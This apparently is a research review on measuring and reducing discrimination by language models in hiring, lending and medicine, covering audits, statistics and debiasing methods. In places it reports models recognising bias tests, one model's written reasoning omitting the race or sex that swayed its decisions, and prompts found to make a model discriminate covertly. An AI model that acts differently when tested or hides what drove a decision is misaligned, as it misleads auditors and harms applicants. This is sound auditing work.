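Anthis and colleagues' remaining argument is that combining fair components can produce an unfair system. Dwork and Ilvento proved this with the example of online advertising. Suppose two equally qualified people, Ana and Ben, each have a 50% chance that an employer will bid to show them a job advert. A shop bids for Ana's attention 80% of the time and for Ben's 20% of the time, because she is more likely to buy household goods. If the shop always outbids the employer, the chances of seeing the job advert are:

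Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

The employer treated them identically, and the shop had a reason to treat them differently, but Ben is four times as likely to hear about the job.

By the theorem, for any two such tasks and any way of settling ties, at least one pair of individually fair components will combine unfairly, though not necessarily every pair. As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing at random, before either advertiser looks at the person, which one may use the space. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, Ana and Ben both have a 25% chance of seeing the job advert.

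A chatbot combines a search engine, a model and an output filter, so this result is a good reason to test the finished product as well as its parts, but it does not show that the product must be unfair. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their own claims mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problems they describe, so their title is too strong. The proofs they cite rule out a guarantee that covers every population and every combination of components. Most of the other obstacles are measurement problems or disagreements about what is fair.

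### Restricting the system to one use

If an employer uses the model only to rank applicants for one kind of job, there is a decision, a known pool of applicants and a reasonable idea of what "qualified" means. That is most of what the definitions of non-discrimination need. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) accordingly defines fairness for a model together with a population of prompts, not for the model alone. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) proposes that evaluators state, for each context, what the benefit or harm is, which factors may legitimately determine who receives it, and which are morally irrelevant. In hiring, the benefit might be an interview, the legitimate factor the applicant's skills, and the irrelevant factor the applicant's ethnicity.

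Generated text can meet a non-discrimination guarantee if the guarantee is specific enough. In *Fair Risk Control*, Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024) start with a set of prompts, a list of groups and lists of sensitive words, such as the names of professions. Their algorithm looks for a group whose prompts make the listed words more probable than average by more than a margin α. It lowers those probabilities and repeats the search until no such group remains. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/α², so halving the margin could take four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers only the chosen words and prompts like those in the set, so a reference letter could still praise a woman too faintly without using any listed word.

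Some criteria are harder to check than others. The employer can run paired tests before it makes any decisions, and can calculate selection rates as soon as it has made them. It can estimate precision after the people it hired have worked for a while. But it usually doesn't learn how well the rejected applicants would have done, so it cannot calculate the miss rate or the false positive rate without assessing them separately. The results apply to one pool of applicants, so the employer has to check again when the pool changes.

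Restricting a model's use does not help if the employer measures the wrong output. Zollo and colleagues simulated hiring in which a model only summarised CVs for the manager. They generated 250 CVs for social workers and made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Small language models wrote the summaries, and another model simulated the manager's decisions. A standard quality score, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the new one, was nearly the same for all four groups. But when the manager model used summaries by Llama-2-7B, which had the best average score, it invited white applicants about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones.

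In one pair of summaries by another model, Diego Hernandez's matched the reference better than John Harris's, but it was a quarter shorter and did not get him an interview. When Llama-2-7B summarised the CVs without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the gap shrank considerably, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries. A human manager might react differently, but the experiment shows why an employer should examine the decisions that generated text influences, where selection rates again have a clear meaning.

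The provider of a general model cannot know every employer's applicants, and an employer often knows little about how the provider trained the model, so neither may be able to test it adequately alone. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information about how people use their models, and want evaluators to design tests for particular uses together with the people affected. Because there are too many uses to test by hand, they also suggest having AI systems generate and grade some of the tests, but they warn that such a system could repeat its own blind spots.

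## Do language models treat people differently by group, and do the tests show it?

Language models often treat people differently by group, but the size and direction of the difference vary between studies. Models up to GPT-4 matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a 2026 audit of 14 models, most of those released since 2024 were slightly more likely to invite applicants with distinctively Black names than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively white names. A later audit of five models found no reliable difference. A model can pass one kind of test and fail another, and few tests reproduce the conditions in which an employer or a bank would use the model.

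### Questions about stereotypes

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. In one item, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair arrive at a lawyer's office, and the model has to say which of them was unable to understand the discussion. The correct choice is "not enough info". Other items include enough information to answer the question, and they test whether the model gives the stereotyped answer anyway.

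When the right answer to such questions was "not enough info", GPT-4 chose it 98% of the time, according to *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). This is good evidence that the model doesn't state stereotypes as facts. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because an employer's system has to decide whether to invite an applicant and can't answer "not enough info".

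Most such benchmarks also treat any difference between groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. Ignoring group membership suits a decision about who gets an interview, but the law sometimes requires people to take account of it. An American shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. In one set, adapted from BBQ, the model has to choose which assumption about the two people at the lawyer's office would be more harmful, and the correct answer is the one about the man with the wheelchair.

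### Association tests

Psychologists measure unspoken associations by timing how quickly people pair words with groups. Bai and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. They gave a model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and told it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. They then calculated:

bias = (wedding words ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

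Suppose the list has eight words about weddings and eight about offices. If Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the other two wedding words and six office words, the score is 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5. A completely stereotyped split scores 1, and an even mix scores 0.

Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models and 33,600 prompts. When GPT-4 had to choose between "white" and "black", it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The result for "black" may partly reflect the word's other meanings, since the scores were lower when the researchers used names of African origin instead. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training can strengthen such associations, because it makes models less likely to interpret an ambiguous word as referring to race.

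A high score can also reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applied the same kind of test to Dutch street slang. All the models linked the slang to names that suggest a migration background, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 showed some of the strongest links. But Straattaal developed largely among young people from migrant families, so the association is partly correct. It would become discrimination if a model used it to reject someone.

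Bai and colleagues tested whether associations are related to decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job. Stereotyped decisions were also more likely when the association score was higher. A rise in the score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of such a decision by about 2.7, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%.

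This link is less informative than it looks. GPT-4 completed the word list and made the decision in the same prompt, so the list may have influenced the decision. The model also had to give each candidate a different job, which few employers would ask it to do. When the researchers instead asked yes/no questions about one person at a time, GPT-4 showed less bias. Asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* uses the forced choice in a medical setting, where a model has to label one of two patients, one white and one Black, "adherent" and the other "resistant". A clinic would have little reason to ask for that, although it might well ask a model to describe one patient.

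### The same message in two dialects

A paired test is closer to a real decision, because the researcher changes one sign of group membership and compares the outputs. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) changed the dialect. One sentence began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner in Standard American English began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the speaker was like and which jobs would suit them.

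When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' top adjectives were all positive, but their top adjectives for speakers of African American English were all negative. GPT-2 and two other early models linked the dialect with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the strongest stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of Americans in 1933 and 1951.

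The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with a job. On a scale where zero means no difference between the dialects, the average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.053. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links with African American English, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. In an imaginary murder trial, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. A general bias against non-standard spelling does not explain the results, because other dialects and text with random errors did not have the same effect.

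These models are now old, so the findings may not apply to current ones, but some likely causes remain. Data filters remove much text in the dialect, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tend to score mainstream English higher. An employer that has a model assess cover letters should therefore test whether dialect, as well as names, affects the assessments.

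### The same application under two names

Most paired tests of hiring change only the applicant's name. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used a close relative of this method. They generated about 361,000 CVs for 20 entry-level jobs, gave each a random name, and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. The qualifications were random too, so they should be the same on average for every group. The table compares each group with white men, and assumes that the employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants:

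| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

A test that compared all Black applicants with all white ones would have found a gap of only 0.07 in the scores, because Black women's high scores nearly cancelled out Black men's low scores. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of a later version, covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

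*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) is a larger comparison of models. The researchers matched fictitious candidates to 6,006 real job adverts and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for either race or sex.

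A model can have an average gap near zero and still treat many individual applicants differently. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers to the two applicants in 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 15%. In each of these pairs, one applicant got an invitation and an otherwise identical one did not, though some of the differences may be computing noise or reactions to a particular name rather than to race.

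Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, extended paired tests to lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking them to rate applications from 1 to 5, make yes/no decisions, or rank four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and none was significant after they corrected for this. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

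This is reassuring for hiring, but the ranking tests in lending and medicine were too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one an earlier study found. The researchers also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and names were the only sign of group membership.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies measured different outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. A model could therefore invite women more often and still suggest lower pay for them.

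Keita and colleagues also changed more than the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a smaller experiment with otherwise identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions produced the rest.

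Even tests of the same model can conflict. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues had it give scores, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues had it make yes/no decisions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two other studies that used the same version of ChatGPT to screen CVs. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

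| Source | Models | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Women ahead, Black men behind |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Invitation | White applicants and men ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 newer models | Invitation | Black applicants and women ahead, or no clear gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, mostly older | Salary estimate | Men ahead |
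| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five from 2026 or shortly before | Rating, decision, ranking | No reliable difference |

Comparing people side by side might reveal biases in models that judging them separately does not. According to HR Dive, a 2024 study of tools that rank CVs found that they favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. Research on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when they ranked requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medicine. They did not find it, so the format of the question does not explain every conflict.

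Gao and colleagues attribute the change since 2023 to post-training, which may have taught models to favour groups that the training text disadvantages. VoxDev's summary also suggests that developers overcorrected. This is plausible, but Gao and colleagues' evidence that the bias reversed over time depends on a single early model, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 already favoured women. Overcorrection would also fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models praised African Americans when asked about them directly but judged speakers of African American English harshly. Developers may have trained models to respond well to obvious signs of race without addressing subtler ones.

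A system that prefers women or minority candidates also puts an employer at legal risk, because bans on direct discrimination protect men and white applicants too. An employer therefore cannot offset a preference for men in one system with a preference for women in another.

### How many pairs a test needs

Small tests cannot settle these disagreements. Suppose a tester submits n pairs of applications. Pairs in which both applicants get the same decision reveal nothing about the gap, so the precision depends on d, the share of pairs with different decisions. If the gap in selection rates is g, its standard error is about √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Therefore:

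n ≈ 2.8² × d ÷ g²

For a gap of one percentage point, g is 0.01. If the system selects about half of the applicants, and its two decisions in a pair are as unrelated as two coin tosses, they differ half of the time and d is 0.5. The tester then needs 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 39,200 pairs. A more consistent system needs fewer, as Gao and colleagues' data show:

| Share of pairs with different decisions | Where it occurred | Pairs needed to detect a one-point gap |
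|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Gemma-4-31B | about 1,800 |
| 5.8% | GPT-3.5-turbo | about 4,550 |
| 15.2% | Llama-3.1-8B | about 11,900 |
| 50% | Unrelated decisions near a 50% selection rate | 39,200 |

With 1,000 pairs and unrelated decisions, a tester can reliably detect only gaps larger than about six percentage points. The pairs also need to cover different CVs and jobs, because repeated trials of one CV provide little information about others.

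A large effect size can also come from a small difference in scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports differences between groups with a Cohen's d above 2, which researchers would normally consider very large. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If a model gives nearly every white woman 82 out of 100 and nearly every Black man 81, with a spread of half a point, Cohen's d is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The importance of that one point depends on the employer's cut-off, and at a cut-off of 82 it could decide nearly every case.

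### Whole products and the four-fifths rule

An audit of a whole product compares outcomes for real applicants. For example, a company's records might show that its system selected 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women. These rates reflect the combined effect of the model, the instructions, any filters and the cut-off. They do not show what caused the gap, because the men and women may have had different qualifications. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

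American employers often judge such figures by the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. In the example, women's rate is 38 ÷ 50 = 76% of men's, so the system fails. If it had selected 490 women, the ratio would be 98% and the system would pass.

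The permitted gap depends on how selective the employer is. If the highest selection rate for any group is 50%, another group's rate can be as low as 40%, a gap of ten points. If the highest rate is 5%, the limit is 4%, a gap of one point. A ten-point gap is much easier to detect than a one-point gap. Near a 50% selection rate, the first takes about 390 applicants from each group and the second takes about 39,200.

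The rule is a rough screen, and the guidelines allow regulators to pursue smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant. A gap of one percentage point means 10,000 fewer invitations for every million applicants from the disadvantaged group. The rule also does not apply to direct discrimination.

### Passing a test and discriminating in use

Zollo and colleagues show in four experiments that a plausible test can lead people to approve the wrong system. In the simulated hiring of social workers, Llama-2-7B passed the standard quality test even though its summaries favoured white applicants. Comparing the summaries' tone, length and mentions of reliability and emotional intelligence revealed warning signs. Gemma-2-2B did better on those measures, and its racial gap was less than two points, compared with about five for Llama-2-7B. However, the test used 250 CVs, so chance could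 explain much of the difference between the two models.

Their second experiment was on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and the researchers put the resulting questions about women to four chatbots. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B seemed the most likely to give offensive answers. But when Mistral-7B wrote the questions, Llama3-8B appeared the safest of the four. A company that used only Mistral-7B to write its test questions could therefore, in good faith, have chosen the chatbot that seemed worst overall.

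The length of the conversation also changed the models' ranking. Zollo and colleagues put hostile questions about gay people to several models, either alone or after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but behaved worse when it came in the middle of a conversation. A tutoring company that tested only single questions would therefore have chosen Gemma-2-9B, even though it behaved worse in the longer conversations that pupils have with a tutor.

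The final experiment varied a setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 that controls how closely its images stick to familiar ones. When the setting was low, a classifier gave pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women similar scores for sexual content. As the researchers raised it, the scores for Latina women rose sharply while the others hardly changed. Users can adjust this setting, so a developer's test at one value would not cover images generated at other values.

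None of these systems was in real use, and the models were small. Three of the experiments measured offensive or sexualised output, which is different from rejecting an applicant. The experiments are still convincing evidence against approving a system on the basis of one test.

### Wording, settings and recognisable tests

The results of hiring tests can also depend on the test conditions. An earlier study that Keita and colleagues describe used 820 versions of a hiring prompt and found that acceptance rates varied between them. In Keita and colleagues' own work, changing the recruiter's role widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others. Vohra and Ravikiran found that two rewordings made almost no difference. Rewording had initially seemed to cause a large change, but they discovered that this part of the test paired Black and white names with different applications.

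They did find that being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any effect of race. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, this could disadvantage groups whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet, and a test that shuffled the list would not detect it.

Many audits also use settings that a product may not. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and turned off intermediate reasoning where they could, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. In a small extra test with reasoning switched on, Vohra and Ravikiran found an even smaller difference in ratings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning also reduces bias in association tests, but only in some cases. Adding realistic detail can increase the differences. Keita and colleagues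 report that when Karvonen and Marks added such detail in a 2025 study, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. A gap that large would fail the four-fifths rule at a selection rate of 50%.

Models can also recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so they may simply have been responding sensibly to identical candidates. When the four candidates had different qualifications, the models never ranked them all equally and mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

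An employer can test its finished system the same way, by mixing matched applications in with ordinary ones and using the same instructions and settings as for real applicants. It would need thousands of matched pairs to detect a one-point gap, but a few hundred would be enough to detect one as large as Karvonen and Marks found.

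## Do methods for reducing discrimination hold up outside the test?

An employer whose system invites Emily more often than Fatima can try to correct the model or its instructions. Rebalancing the training data is a job for the developer, and a filter that checks each letter separately cannot detect the gap. Telling a model not to discriminate works well in short tests, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points have returned when the prompt described a real company. Editing the model's internal representation of race and sex has kept such gaps below 2.5 points, though researchers have shown this for only a few groups and models. Some other corrections may themselves be unlawful.

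### Telling the model not to discriminate

The cheapest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, but it now predicts "yes" or "no" from a text that includes the instruction, so the probabilities shift. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested this on Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a visa. Each was a paragraph about one person, in 135 versions that differed only in age, gender and race. They compared each group with white men of 60:

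score = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the group − ln(p/(1 − p)) for a white man of 60

A score of zero means no difference, and a score of 1 would raise the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 73%. Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

Two instructions worked especially well. One stated that discrimination was illegal. The other told Claude that a technical quirk had left personal characteristics in the profile, and that it should decide as if they had been removed. With either instruction, the average score was about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new decisions also had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model can eliminate every difference by giving everyone the same answer.

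Telling a small model not to discriminate can make its decisions more unequal. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters judge fictional university and job applicants. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate increased inequality between races by 45% in admissions and more than doubled it in hiring. When told to disregard affirmative action, the model rejected everyone. Llama 3.2 3B accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions.

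Instructions can also overcorrect. In one test in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a model given examples that contradicted stereotypes answered 95% of anti-stereotypical items correctly but only 80% of stereotypical ones. Giving the model a kinder personality is no substitute for an instruction about bias. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) found that such personas changed the tone of three models' writing but did not reliably narrow the differences between groups.

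### Adding a real company to the prompt

Tamkin and colleagues warned that their paragraphs were shorter than the documents people would use in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used more detailed documents in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real CVs from IT workers and tried four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was below two percentage points in all four open models tested.

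Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the average gap across the four instructions rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every significant gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. The gaps remained about the same size when they removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text.

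Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

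Later results are mixed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups in a similar task, and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five newer models found no reliable gap either. The twelve-point figure is therefore not a general estimate of hiring bias. But the experiment shows that an instruction can pass a test with one prompt and fail with another.

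### Hiding names and other signals

An employer can delete names, photographs, nationalities and pronouns from a CV before giving it to the model, to keep them from influencing the output. This fails when the rest of the CV reveals the same information, as it often does.

For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of CVs for Australian office jobs, without names and with identical language entries. Most versions contained a few sentences about community work, activities or interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always identified it when the clues were explicit, but between 9% and 69% of the time when the clues were faintest.

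Gender is also hard to hide. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models. The applicant's gender was still easy to predict after the CVs were anonymised and rewritten in gender-neutral language, but ethnicity was not.

A model that can guess an applicant's background does not necessarily use that guess. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the CVs from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points. The scores are reassuring, but the yes/no decisions provide little evidence because every CV met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone.

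Karvonen and Marks did find an effect on decisions. They removed direct signs of race from the applications and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. Editing the models to target race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was part of the reason, though college names can also signal prestige. An employer could hide the college as well, but it may have good reason to want to know where someone studied.

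The way an employer checks the result can falsely suggest discrimination. Chen and Xiao also had models pick the better of two CVs. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first, and in one comparison minority applicants appeared to be selected at only 39% of the Anglo rate. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

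### Preference training

Developers can also reduce bias in post-training by having raters prefer answers that treat groups fairly. The provider does this once, and every deployer gets the resulting model.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers six models and three decision tasks, adds evidence that such training may have overcorrected. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Tamkin and colleagues suggested overcorrection as a possible cause in 2023, but nobody has established that it is the cause. A clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version.

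Post-training may also suppress a bias without removing the information behind it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but its internal values for the two groups grew further apart through most of its layers. When the researchers added a multiple of this difference to the values in a middle layer, nearly all the decisions they targeted flipped.

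The multiples ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference, so this does not show that an ordinary change of name would affect anyone's mortgage. Another language model found prompts that made Gemma disadvantage Black applicants without openly asking for discrimination, which is more worrying for a deployer. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer also made the model consistently biased. A bank that buys a fair model and adapts it should therefore test it again.

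### Editing the model's representation of race or sex

Instead of asking a model to ignore race, researchers can try to erase what it has inferred about race while it is running. At each layer, the model represents every word as a long list of numbers, or vector. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that corresponds to race. They did the same for sex. For each direction, they changed every vector v as follows:

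v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the groups average 2 and 4, so b is 3. Applicants at 4.3 and 1.8 both move to 3. Later layers then receive the same value along that direction for both applicants, while the rest of each vector is unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks took the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' hypothetical decisions and applied them to the real CVs. In four open models, the edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points and most to below 1, including when the college was the only clue to race. Average acceptance rates in the simple tests changed by no more than 1.8 points. The edit worked much better than the instructions, but a 2.5-point gap can still matter. If an employer invites 10% of one group and 7.5% of another, the ratio is 75%, which fails the American four-fifths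 rule.

Other attempts have been less successful. Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of the model that tracked race and replaced each applicant's values there with the average for all applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. The method they developed on admissions prompts also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they changed only the format of the admissions prompt. Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to every word at every layer of larger models, which may be why their method carried over better.

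An employer that uses a commercial model through another company's interface usually can't make such edits, because it has no access to the model's internal values. The provider would have to make them. Karvonen and Marks could not apply their edit to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, so it is unknown how well it would work on those models.

### Removing only some causes of a difference

Sometimes a user wants to keep part of a difference between groups. An employer, for example, may accept a pay gap that comes from differences in applicants' qualifications, but not one that comes directly from their sex. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method that separates these two kinds of gap. The method generates descriptions of invented people, which can be used, for instance, to test an employment service without real people's records.

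A causal diagram specifies which variables influence which others. In a simple diagram, sex and age influence education, employment and salary, education influences employment and salary, and employment influences salary. The difference in salary between men and women then has three parts:

total gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The direct effect goes straight from sex to salary, while the indirect effect goes through education or employment. The spurious effect arises because the men and women in the data differ in age, which also affects salary.

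The method works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request, and a statistical model estimates from survey data how they are related.
2. The user confirms the causal diagram and chooses which effects to remove. The user can also exempt pathways that pass through a variable justified by business necessity, such as education.
3. The method adjusts the data to remove the chosen effects. To remove every effect of sex on later variables, it gives women the outcomes they would have had if they had been men.
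4. It draws a complete record from the adjusted data, and the language model turns the record into a story.

If the diagram is right and the user removes all the effects of sex, women and men of the same age have the same distribution of outcomes:

P(outcome | woman, age) = P(outcome | man, age)

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three American surveys and one synthetic population. The surveys covered differences by race or sex in outcomes such as income, salary, drug use and diabetes. The table gives average gaps in percentage points:

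| Outcome | Effects removed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outcomes, such as income | All | 8.65 | 0.64 |
| Final outcomes, such as diabetes | All | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Salary below $50,000 (synthetic population) | All except those through education | 9.27 | 4.15 |

The results were similar for all four language models, mainly because they only wrote up records that the statistical model had already chosen. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the method can control invented profiles, but no evidence that it would stop a language model from discriminating when it evaluates a real CV.

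The method also requires representative data and a correct causal diagram. Okanović and colleagues asked language models to propose diagrams for 12 cases, with the variables listed in five different orders. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, and the best open model did so in 36. Five of Astra's mismatches concerned whether working hours influence the type of employer someone chooses, or the type of employer determines the hours. Both are plausible, but they can lead to different results. Suppose women earn less because they work for the type of employer that offers fewer hours. If the user exempts the type of employer, the method keeps this difference under the second diagram. Under the first, it attributes the difference to hours alone and removes it.

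A court could disagree that a pathway labeled a business necessity is one in law. For example, it could find that a degree has no bearing on the job, even if the software was designed to preserve the degree's influence.

### Other groups and other tasks

A method that reduces discrimination against one group may not reduce it against another. Karvonen and Marks edited race and sex, comparing only Black with white applicants and men with women, so their results don't show whether the method works for age or disability. Developers' own training seems to have similar gaps. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored close to zero for gender and race but 60 for age on the ambiguous questions in the BBQ benchmark, where 100 means that every answer follows the stereotype.

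Reducing one bias can increase another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions. The targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while other categories deteriorated significantly in 31.5% of checks. The score used also falls when a model gets worse at recognising sensible sentences, so not all of the deterioration was bias. One method, a simple edit that removed a bias direction from a single layer, reduced the model's bias towards the targeted stereotype in only 35% of trials.

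A correction that suits hiring can be wrong for another task. Wang and colleagues found that asking models to correct their own bias could make them worse at recognising legitimate differences between groups. For example, an American synagogue may legally consider only Reform Jews for an executive director who will plan its policies. A legal assistant instructed to treat all religions alike could wrongly say that this is illegal.

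### When the correction is itself discrimination

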